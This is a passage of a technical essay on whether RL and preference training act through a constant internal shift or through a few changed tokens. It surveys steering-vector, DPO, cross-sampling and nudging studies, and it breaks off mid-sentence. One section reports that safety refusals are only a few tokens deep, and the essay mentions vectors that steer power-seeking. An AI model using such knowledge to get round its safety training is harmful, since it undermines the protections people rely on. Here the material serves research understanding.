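A similar argument applies to language models, although the details differ. Adding a vector at every position shifts both the query at the current position, by δ_q, and the keys at all earlier positions, by δ_k. The attention score for an earlier position j becomes

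(q + δ_q) · (k_j + δ_k) = q · k_j + δ_q · k_j + (q + δ_q) · δ_k.

The last term is the same for every j, so it cancels when the model converts scores to attention shares (leaving aside rescaling and position encoding). The term δ_q · k_j remains, and it depends on the text. In the example about salt and ice, a vector could shift every query toward the keys typical of technical vocabulary. The model would then attend more to "freezing point" wherever it has appeared, and the shift would matter much less in a response without technical vocabulary.

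A constant vector in the middle of a transformer can therefore change token probabilities a lot at a few positions and very little at most others, so it needn't have the large KL penalty of the toy model's shared parameter.

A steering vector s added after the last layer lacks this flexibility. If W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector h into logits, then W_U(h + s) = W_U h + W_U s, ignoring the final rescaling, so s adds the same amount to a given word's logit at every position. A steering vector can therefore amount to a general preference for certain words. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that a last-layer vector trained on mathematics acts mainly on the first token.

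### Why image models can't settle the question for text

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary and then treats that choice as fixed, so an early choice can change everything that follows. The token-local explanation depends on this possibility. Image generation with a diffusion model has no real counterpart to it, because the model revises all patches of the image together at each step.

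A constant vector that improves an image must do so through the network's internal processing. In a language model, such a vector could improve a response the same way, or it could change the opening words and the model would continue from them as usual. Matching the reward wouldn't show which happened. All the image and video models that Meral and colleagues tested were trained with policy gradients, so their results don't cover DPO even for images.

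### Language models trained on mathematics

For text, the closest equivalent is an experiment using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues added one trainable vector after each layer of a language model and froze everything else. A response earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, this means training about 131,000 numbers.

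The team compared the vectors with full training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH. The table shows accuracy for models trained and tested on the same dataset. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, is the vectors' gain as a share of the gain from full training.

| Model | Dataset | Before training | Full training | Vectors only | Share of gain |
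|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
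| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

The vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain in every case. After training on GSM8K, three of the four models scored higher on MATH with vectors than with full training.

A model that scores 0.6% on grade-school problems probably solves more of them than that but fails to put its answers in a box. Learning to use the box could produce much of its improvement, and changing a few tokens might be enough for that. The instruction-tuned Llama model is a better test because it already answered 66% of the GSM8K problems correctly. Its vectors matched full training on GSM8K and came within two points of it on MATH, although some of this model's gains may also have come from better formatting.

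LoRA, whose changes depend on the input, came closer to full training than the vectors did in five of the six cases where the vectors fell short, so input-dependent changes seem to have helped. Sinii and colleagues attribute this difference to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream. A constant shift therefore accounts for most of the gain, but not quite all of it.

The team also compared the vectors in the Llama Instruct model with the rows of the matrix that produces logits. The vector at layer 17 aligned with words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 with "because", "therefore" and "however". They interpret this as a stage that checks the reasoning, followed by one that links the statements. The comparison is only suggestive because, as they acknowledge, later layers can change a vector's effect before it reaches the output. The layer-30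 result also fits a simpler explanation, that training made connecting words more likely throughout the response.

### Vectors trained on preferences

Mathematical answers are either right or wrong, whereas human preferences cover tone, content, format and much else. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced a way to train a steering vector on preferences, called bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). It uses the DPO loss but changes only a vector v at one layer. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B to prompt x, the loss is

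−log σ( β · [ log( π_v(A | x) / π(A | x) ) − log( π_v(B | x) / π(B | x) ) ] ),

where π is the original model and π_v is the same model with v added. In a random half of the updates, the method subtracts v and swaps the two responses. Training therefore makes v promote a behavior and −v promote its opposite. When the model generates text, the method adds the vector at every token position.

BiPO was developed because averaged vectors sometimes failed. An earlier method showed the model a multiple-choice question followed by the answer "A" or "B", and averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter. In one example, the question was whether to secretly keep some discovered gold, and "A" meant keeping it. With "A" already given as the answer and the averaged vector added, the model still wrote that it couldn't recommend keeping the gold. Its activations at the letter evidently didn't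 represent the intention to act on that answer.

Preference-trained vectors can control broad behaviors such as power-seeking, in both directions, but the best training method varies. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) trained vectors on Gemma 2 2B for questions about everyday life in different countries. For prompts that named a Portuguese-speaking country, average accuracy was 26.2% without steering, 31.2% with BiPO, 42.8% with an averaged vector and 44.0% with their own method, YaPO. A vector may therefore fail because of how researchers found it, and a better constant vector may exist.

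YaPO trains its vector on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Because the autoencoder sets negative feature values to zero, the resulting shift can vary. For example, lowering a feature by 2 takes it from 5 to 3 where it is active, but does nothing where it is already zero. This makes the method slightly more flexible than an ordinary steering vector.

It is also unclear how well BiPO works at scale. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that it works less well on production-sized models, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes BiPO vectors trained to make Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Vectors in the middle layers worked best. A change to the whole output could have the most effect there, since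 the model has already partly processed the text and several layers remain to use the shifted state.

These vectors mostly target one behavior that the researchers chose in advance, and the training pairs differ in that behavior. An ordinary preference dataset mixes many attributes, some of which conflict, so it is unclear how much of the gain from general preference training a constant vector could recover.

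### The argument that DPO itself is steering

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically for a stronger conclusion, that ordinary DPO already works by moving activations along a nearly fixed direction. In this account, DPO leaves a model's internal beliefs in place and acts as low-rank steering, which uses only a few directions.

The argument starts with a choice between two next tokens. Let h be the final vector at the current position, and let e_v be the row of the output matrix for token v. The token's logit is h · e_v, so its log-probability is

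log π(v) = h · e_v − log Z, where Z = Σ_u exp(h · e_u).

Z is the same for every candidate token because they all share the context. Subtracting the log-probability of a rejected token from that of a preferred one therefore removes it:

log π(preferred) − log π(rejected) = h · (e_preferred − e_rejected).

DPO trains the model to increase this gap relative to the reference model. If the output rows are held fixed, the gap rises fastest when h moves along the difference e_preferred − e_rejected. If DPO could adjust h directly, each update would add a multiple of this difference to h, as a steering vector would.

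The identity is exact for this one comparison. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that for complete responses it holds only where the two texts first diverge. Suppose the preferred response begins "Salt lowers the" and the rejected one begins "Salt makes ice". The first token is the same and contributes nothing to the gap. At the second token the context is still the same, so the direction is e_lowers − e_makes. At the third token, the model has read "Salt lowers" in one case and "Salt makes" in the other. The final vectors now differ, and so do the values of Z. Writing the two cases with + and −, the third token contributes

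h⁺ · e_the − h⁻ · e_ice − log Z⁺ + log Z⁻.

The Z terms no longer cancel, and there is no single vector h to move. Every later token adds another such expression, so in a long response the identity covers only a small part of what DPO trains on.

The direction also changes from pair to pair. Another pair might diverge at "Sure" and "Sorry", and e_Sure − e_Sorry need not point the same way as e_lowers − e_makes. Jafari and colleagues note that claiming one approximately fixed direction requires a further assumption, which Raina and colleagues supply with a local approximation. Whether the directions line up across a preference dataset is an empirical question.

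Even where the identity is exact, it doesn't support the whole-output explanation over the token-by-token one. Moving the final vector along e_lowers − e_makes raises the probability of "lowers" relative to "makes", and a token-local change could do the same.

Some evidence suggests that a single direction suits certain attributes better than others. Jafari and colleagues trained adapters on preferences so that their effect could vary with the context. For each of 150 concepts, they compared the average shift with a vector obtained by averaging activation differences. The two agreed better for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for developing a discussion or framing an argument. Poor agreement rules out only that particular averaged vector, so another constant direction might still work. But human preferences plausibly include both kinds of attribute, and a constant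 shift may explain better formatting more fully than better arguments.

### Does ordinary training use such a vector?

Even if a constant vector is sufficient for a gain, ordinary training may have produced that gain differently, because a vector and a set of weight changes could reach the same reward in different ways. Meral and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the vector is necessary, and several of their results show why.

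Two fits for the OCR reward, which differed in their starting points and training details, gained 0.317 and 0.324 points. Yet their vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same direction. Since different vectors work almost equally well, a successful vector can't be assumed to reproduce the change that training made. Another test used the changes that the trained LoRAs actually made, averaged across inputs. Adding only these averages closed 62.5% of the squared velocity gap between the original model and the PickScore model, and 30.8% of the gap for OCR. Much of what ordinary training changed therefore depended on the input, even though most of the reward gain didn't require input-dependent changes.

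Other results suggest that the vectors and ordinary training overlap. The PickScore model had learned to produce less colorful and less varied images, and its fitted vectors reproduced both side effects almost exactly. The trained models also relied on the same attention route as the vectors, and kept only about a quarter of their gains when image patches used the original model's prompt keys and values. When the OCR model instead received keys and values from the original model with OCR vectors added, it kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with 44.0% with PickScore vectors. Vectors fitted to random weight changes of about the same effect size matched those changes only about half as closely, so reward training produced a change that constant vectors approximate unusually well.

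Research on robots provides more direct evidence, because it uses parts of the trained model itself. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements through a denoising process similar to image generation. Some modules in these models receive only the number of the current denoising step, so their output is the same for every image and instruction. In one model, π0.5, reinforcement learning raised success on the ManiSkill benchmark from 42.2% to 89.1%. Keeping the training changes only in these modules gave 87.5%, while keeping them everywhere else gave 49.4%. The effect was much weaker in another model, GR00T N1.5, where training raised success from 54.4% to 90.3% but the changes in these modules alone gave only 61.3%. The team also found low-rank weight changes in these modules,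 but not in the image and video models they examined.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* shows that a language model can at least learn a shift of this kind through ordinary training. A student model trained on the outputs of a teacher with an added steering vector learned to imitate the steering. But a vector-like solution was natural for that data, and human preference data does not come from a steered model.

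A forum post, *alignment may be localized a short and albeitly limited*, looks at preference tuning directly. Its author transplanted activations from a tuned model's middle layers into the base model, which made the base model more likely to produce responses that people had labeled as preferable. A low-rank version of the activations kept nearly the full effect. The author describes the study as limited. A low-rank change also need not be constant, because the amount added along each direction can vary with the text. The transplanted activations can also contain information about which token should come next, so the result is compatible with token-local changes too.

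## The view that reward changes a few decisive tokens

At most positions in a response, a model trained with reinforcement learning would pick the same next token as the original model. On the token-local view, the gain comes from the few positions where training has made a different token more likely, and the rest of the response follows from those choices much as the original model would have written it.

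Cross-sampling, which swaps tokens between the original and trained models, can test this view. If the view is right, the original model should improve when it uses the trained model's tokens wherever the two disagree, and the trained model should lose its gain when it uses the original model's tokens in those places. Both predictions hold for models trained on mathematics. Researchers have made similar measurements of where models disagree after preference training, but there is much less evidence that these disagreements cause the improvement.

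### Where the two models disagree

The most complete test is *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba. It studied the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RLVR. Both were trained with algorithms that calculate a response's advantage by comparing its score with those of other responses to the same prompt. SimpleRL restricts changes fairly tightly, while DAPO has no KL penalty and gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability.

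Each trained model answered every problem from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, 32 times. At each position in these responses, the team gave the base model and the trained model the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities, P and Q. They used the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two:

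JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ_v P(v) · log( P(v) / M(v) ).

The divergence is 0 when the two models give every token the same probability and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no possible token in common. If the base model gives two words 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.10, the team's cutoff for high divergence.

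More than 83% of token positions had near-zero divergence from the base model under DAPO, and more than 98% did under SimpleRL. The DAPO figure is more striking because that training had no KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model. A shared internal shift could still produce sparse divergence, since grammar and context already determine most tokens.

The main measurement also misses some changes. The team sampled from the smallest set of top tokens that together have at least 70% probability, and compared the models on those sets. If training raises a token's probability from 75% to 99%, it is the only token in the set before and after, so the divergence is zero. But when the team repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions, the divergence was still concentrated at a small share of positions.

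On average, the models differed most near the beginning of a response and slightly more at the end than in the middle. The team links the early differences to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and stopping. But individual responses had high-divergence positions throughout. These positions can't be identified by word alone, since "the" was among the most frequent tokens at them, yet the models agreed at most of its occurrences.

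A model trained from the same base by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on 42,000 examples from a dataset of reasoning traces, differed from the base model at many more positions than the RLVR models did, with raised divergence across the whole response. The extended version of *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also reports that SFT changed the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, in relative terms. So not every kind of training produces sparse divergence. However, the SFT model was imitating text from another source, while the RLVR models learned from their own responses, so the contrast may reflect the origin of the text as much as the use of a reward.

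### Swapping the tokens

In forward cross-sampling, the base model writes the response, but the trained model supplies a token wherever the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exceeds a threshold ε. The base model then continues from that token. The threshold was 0.03 for SimpleRL on AIME 2024 and somewhat higher for DAPO. In reverse cross-sampling, the trained model writes the response and the base model supplies the tokens at high-divergence positions.

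The team also capped the number of switches, after which one model finished the response alone. This showed how accuracy changes as more tokens come from the other model. The table counts only switches that produced a different token. In the first row, for example, the trained model supplied about 75 tokens per response, but only 38 differed from the base model's choice.

| Test | Training | Direction | Changed tokens per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
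|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
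| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

The base model matched the SimpleRL model on AIME 2024 when 38 tokens per response were replaced with the SimpleRL model's choices. Replacing 29 tokens per response in the other direction erased the SimpleRL model's gain. DAPO improved the model more, and the same two results took about 280 and 173 replacements. Both kinds of replacement, called forward and reverse cross-sampling, also worked on Mistral-Small-24B, a model from a different developer.

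Part of this result follows from the procedure. With no limit on switches, the mixed model uses the trained model's probabilities wherever the two models being mixed differ by more than ε, so it shouldn't behave very differently from the trained model. Meng and colleagues prove that when ε is a threshold on KL divergence, the KL divergence between the mixed model's responses and the trained model's is at most ε times the average number of positions without a switch. That bound is loose for a response of a thousand tokens, so recovery was likely but not guaranteed, and the informative finding is how few tokens had to change.

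As a control, the team replaced tokens at random positions with the DAPO model's tokens, and accuracy rose slowly. Replacements were counted even when both models had the same token, so most of the random ones probably changed nothing. The control therefore doesn't show that high-divergence tokens matter more than an equal number of real changes elsewhere.

Reverse cross-sampling may do more than remove the gain from training, because accuracy on AIME 2025 fell below the base model's. The trained model may be worse at continuing text that contains another model's tokens.

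### How decisive the tokens are

Accuracy rose and fell gradually with the number of switches. The first few had a measurable effect, but no single switch accounted for most of the gain. If each reverted token cut the chance of a correct answer by the same proportion, each of the 29 tokens that lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 8.3% would cut it by about 4%, and each of DAPO's 173 tokens by about 1%. The real effects surely vary a lot, but on average these tokens aren't very decisive individually. RLVR seems to slightly improve many of the decisions that an answer to a hard problem depends on.

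The trained model's top tokens were rarely new. At high-divergence positions, its top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, it was already the base model's top token, and only its probability had changed. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The base model could thus have produced most of these tokens, but did so less consistently. Meng and colleagues add that the few unlikely tokens that training promotes may still matter, since they are more common in the stronger DAPO model.

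Accuracy fell even though the base model's replacements were mostly plausible, and a reader would often consider the original and replacement words interchangeable. This fits the idea that a small choice changes what the model writes next, even when the choice isn't a mistake.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, multiplying each token's advantage by a weight based on its divergence, meaning how much its probabilities had recently changed. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when they gave more weight to high-divergence tokens, and to 44.9% when they gave more weight to low-divergence ones. If only the high-divergence tokens mattered, the second scheme shouldn't have worked about as well as the first.

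### Training on uncertain tokens only

Another experiment restricts which tokens contribute to the update in the first place. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, selected tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ_v π(v) · log π(v).

They collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which is roughly the entropy when a model is 99.9% sure of one token. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which corresponds to a choice between two tokens at about 60% and 40%. High-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "since" and "suppose". Low-entropy tokens mostly finished a word, a piece of code or a formula.

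The team then trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.8% to 63.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 45.2% to 50.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model barely changed, going from 33.3% to 34.6%. Training that model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The method also beat ordinary DAPO on Llama 3.1 8B, but both scored so low that the team considers this result less convincing.

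The policy gradient barely changes the logits of predictable, low-entropy tokens, which fits the finding that leaving them out loses little. It doesn't explain why the larger models did better without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropping these tokens helps the model keep exploring different lines of reasoning.

The experiment controls which tokens supply the training signal, but training can still change the model's behavior at other tokens. Tomihari's analysis of learning dynamics showed that an update from one context affects others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on the word "however" alone could therefore adjust a representation that the model uses throughout the response. After ordinary DAPO training, about 87% of the highest-entropy positions were the same as in the base model, so training mostly preserved where the model was uncertain. But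 Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

The small percentage of tokens changed in cross-sampling can be a large share of the decisions in a response. If only about 20% of tokens involve a real choice, going by the entropy figures, then changing 3.86% of tokens changes about a fifth of the choices, and DAPO's 7.8% is about two fifths. These fractions are rough, because the figures come from different models and some changes occur where the base model was confident.

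### Style words in chat models

Studies of chat models found sparse differences before the work on mathematics did. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. Given the same preceding text, the base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% among its top three.

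The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, including openings such as "Thank" and "Here", contrasts such as "However", and words from refusals and safety warnings. Words that carried factual content were mostly the same in both models. The gap between the models also shrank as the response went on, and after about the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. One reason is that the base model was predicting from the chat model's text. After "Thank you for asking! The", even a base model is likely to continue with an answer.

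Newer models show a similar pattern. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. On mathematics problems, when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model gave its top token less than 10% probability, the chat model's top token was different more than 90% of the time. The base model gave its top token less than 50% probability at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the chat model's choice fell outside the base model's top three. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained for reasoning. Of the tokens the SFT model chose, the base model ranked 78.9% first and 5.5% outside its top three. Reinforcement learning caused smaller shifts.

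SFT may account for much of this pattern in chat models. Lin and colleagues found similarly few shifted tokens, and many of the same words, in two chat models tuned only with SFT. So Llama 2 may well have learned to use "However" and "Here" by imitation, before any training on reward. The measurements are evidence that large differences between chat and base models can be sparse, but they don't show which of those differences RLHF caused.

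### The first words of a refusal

Safety training is a clearer case, because refusing is a single decision that a model usually makes at the start of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B the same harmful requests and harmful answers. They found that the per-token KL divergence between each model's base and chat versions was far higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later on.

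The team also started the base models' responses with a fixed phrase, a simple form of forward cross-sampling. Without it, the Llama 2 base model responded harmfully to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the response began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. On ordinary requests, a few opening words therefore reproduce nearly the whole effect of training on this behavior.

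Qi and colleagues' explanation for RLHF is that the model learns from its own responses. Once it nearly always begins with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it learns hardly anything from the reward about what to do after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the gradient. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so the strongest training signal is on the tokens that begin it.

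*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues more generally that SFT, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their gradients on early tokens because those tokens affect every later prediction. If this were the main influence, changes should concentrate in early tokens whatever the model learns. But in Meng and colleagues' comparison, SFT on reasoning traces raised divergence across the whole response.

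Recent safety-trained models also depart from the early pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the user's intent before deciding whether to help. Safety training changed its probabilities throughout the assessment. The difference peaked near the token that states the decision and then faded. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety with verifiable rewards. Their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but was low on general prompts. Where training changes a model therefore seems to depend on where the model makes its decision. Sustained divergence across a response also fits poorly with the idea of a few decisive tokens.

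### Whether tone has pivotal tokens

Mathematics may be unusually favorable to the token-local view because a solution has pivotal steps, and getting one wrong can lose the entire reward. But when responses are rewarded for a friendly tone or concrete advice, replacing one encouraging phrase with a neutral one would leave most of a response's appeal intact. The gain from preference training might therefore be spread across too many tokens for a few swaps to transfer it.

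That objection has some force, but a quality that runs through a response can still depend on relatively few tokens, since a model that has started a list tends to continue it. Even changing one token in ten means about two changes per sentence, which is a small percentage but still affects the whole response. Preference rewards may also have pivotal tokens. Chen and colleagues warn that a small set of tokens or patterns with an outsized effect on the reward model can dominate the training updates, though they argue this rather than measure it.

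The closest experiment on open-ended responses tests nudging, a method from Fei and colleagues. A large base model writes the response, and a small chat model supplies the next word whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold, 30% or 40% in the main tests. The small model supplies about 10% of the tokens. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and reasoning.

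| Family | Large base model | Small chat model | Large chat model | Large base model with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The combination outperformed the small chat model in every family, so the improvement didn't come only from the small model's own knowledge. On a separate set of open-ended instructions, GPT-4o rated the combination about as highly as the chat models. This suggests that a minority of tokens can account for much of the difference in helpfulness between chat and base models, including in tasks with no single correct answer.

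However, Nudging doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT. A base model's low score can also mean that it didn't answer in the expected way. The small model determines when the response ends, which could account for some of the gain. The method also has no reverse version that puts the base model's words back into a chat model's response.

Other methods have similar limits. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) switches between a base model and its chat version token by token, to combine the base model's variety with the chat model's quality. But the chat model always supplies the first token and determines when the response ends, so the method can't show how much the first token and the stopping point contribute. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients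 to guide changes at positions where the language model is uncertain. But it makes these changes during generation, so it doesn't show which tokens RLHF would have changed.

No published study appears to have run forward and reverse cross-sampling between an SFT checkpoint and the same model after training on a preference reward, so the strongest evidence that a small share of tokens produces the gain comes from RLVR on mathematics. It is still unknown how many token swaps would transfer the gain from RLHF.

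## When an internal shift and a few changed tokens are the same change

Training can change an internal state that the model uses at every position and still alter only a few of its token choices. A single steering vector added at every position can also get most of its effect from changing one word. So we can't infer from a small number of changed tokens that the cause was local, or from a successful steering vector that a shared internal state produced the improvement. Most of the experiments on this point use models trained on mathematics, but token probabilities are calculated the same way after any kind of training.

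### How a uniform shift can look sparse

A language model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. Adding d to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds, p / (1 − p), by e^d. Its new probability is

p′ = p · e^d / (1 − p + p · e^d).

If d = 2, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4 at every position. The table shows the effect on the token's probability. It also gives the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the old and new distributions, the measure that *Sparse but Critical* uses to compare models.

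| Probability before | Probability after adding 2 to the logit | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The same shift produces nearly 500 times as much divergence where the token had a 50% chance as where it had a 99.9% chance. Although the shift acted equally on every position, someone comparing the two models would see changes where the original model was uncertain and almost none elsewhere.

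The entropy measurements showed that models are nearly certain of much of the text they write, and boosting "because" has almost no effect where grammar rules the word out. So when most positions barely change after training, a shared shift explains the result as well as a set of separate local changes does.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines the effect of keeping only a rank-1 part of the weight changes from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which changes a weight matrix's output along only one direction. This part alone captured the most important changes in token choice and recovered much of the reasoning improvement.

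### Where the base model was already confident

A uniform shift does not easily explain changes at positions where the base model was nearly certain. *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO overrode some confident predictions, while SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model had been uncertain.

Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 99.9% and a single alternative the remaining 0.1%. Adding ln 999, or about 6.9, to the alternative's logit would make the two equally likely. At any other position where that alternative started at 10%, the same boost would raise it to about 99%. A boost applied at every position and large enough to overturn confident predictions would therefore cause obvious changes in many other places. A fixed preference for certain words fits the SimpleRL results better than the DAPO results.

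Part of the difference arises because DAPO lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with a looser rather than a tighter limit on these gains increased the share of high-divergence positions where the base model had been confident.

A shift in the middle of the network can avoid this problem because its effect on the logits varies with the text. Overturned predictions are therefore evidence against a constant preference for particular words, but they don't rule out a shared internal state.

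Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, directly tested whether a constant preference for certain tokens improves accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model often used words that signal a second look, such as "Wait" and words starting with "Re". Adding either 2 or 4 to the base model's logit for "Re" gave an accuracy of 8.5%, a drop from 10.0% that is within the variation between runs. A fixed rule forcing the model to write "Wait" at certain points lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

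When the team instead used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, they recovered 90.5% of the gain. The useful changes evidently depended on context, and boosting one noticeable fragment everywhere didn't reproduce them. But the team chose these rules by hand, and a trained bias across the whole vocabulary could work better.

### A constant vector that mostly changes the first word

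A steering vector after the last layer is such a bias. In the experiments where vectors in all layers nearly matched full training, it was hard to tell what any single vector did because the layers could work together. Sinii and colleagues, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, therefore trained a vector at one layer at a time, froze the rest of the model, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

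The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when the models sample their tokens. The percentages are shares of the gain from full training, calculated from the reported scores.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 (51%) | 14.7 (20%) |
| Vector at the next-to-last layer | 36.9 (77%) | 20.1 (57%) |
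| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 (87%) | 24.7 (88%) |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 (97%) | 25.8 (96%) |
| Full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed just over half the gap to full training. To find out which tokens the vector promoted, the team compared it with the rows of the matrix that produces logits, and "To" matched best. When they measured token probabilities on 1,000 prompts, the vector again raised "To" the most, mainly at the first token of the answer.

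Because of the softmax function, a vector added at every position can change the output mainly at one. Suppose "To" has a 20% chance of opening an answer and a 0.01% chance of coming next at a particular position mid-sentence. Adding 3 to its logit in both places raises these chances to 83% and 0.2%.

To test whether the word mattered, the team removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. The original model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. So although the vector was the same throughout the response, most of its benefit came from changing the first token. Training on a different dataset also produced a vector that promoted "To" at the start.

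The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last-layer vector closed only a fifth of the gap and didn't align closely with any one token. It mainly made "Step" more likely as the first word, and adding "Step" to the prompt also improved accuracy. When the model always picked its most likely token, the added word helped more than the vector. The team suggests this may be because the vector can't be turned off after the first token, so it disturbs later ones.

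Some of the gains in the table may arise because training makes the models more consistent in choosing tokens they already preferred. If the untrained models always pick their most likely token instead of sampling, Qwen's accuracy rises from 14.3 to 24.8 and Llama's from 11.7 to 21.5, about a third of Qwen's gain from full training and two thirds of Llama's. More consistent choices would affect every uncertain position without requiring any representation of what makes an answer good. Without sampling, Qwen's last-layer vector still raises accuracy from 24.8 to 38.7, but Llama's makes almost no difference (21.5 without it and 21.6 with it).

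### What vectors in earlier layers do

A vector added at the next-to-last layer still passes through the last layer, which applies attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Sinii and colleagues added the Qwen vector at different points in the last layer to find out which part mattered.

When the vector bypassed the whole layer, accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector. When it bypassed only attention, it kept more than half of its accuracy gain. A new vector trained at the point just after attention worked as well as the original. The vector therefore acted mainly through the MLP and its direct effect on the logits.

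The rest of the gain went through one attention head, but didn't depend on which tokens that head attended to. A head's attention shares a_j always add up to 1, so adding the same vector c to every value v_j gives

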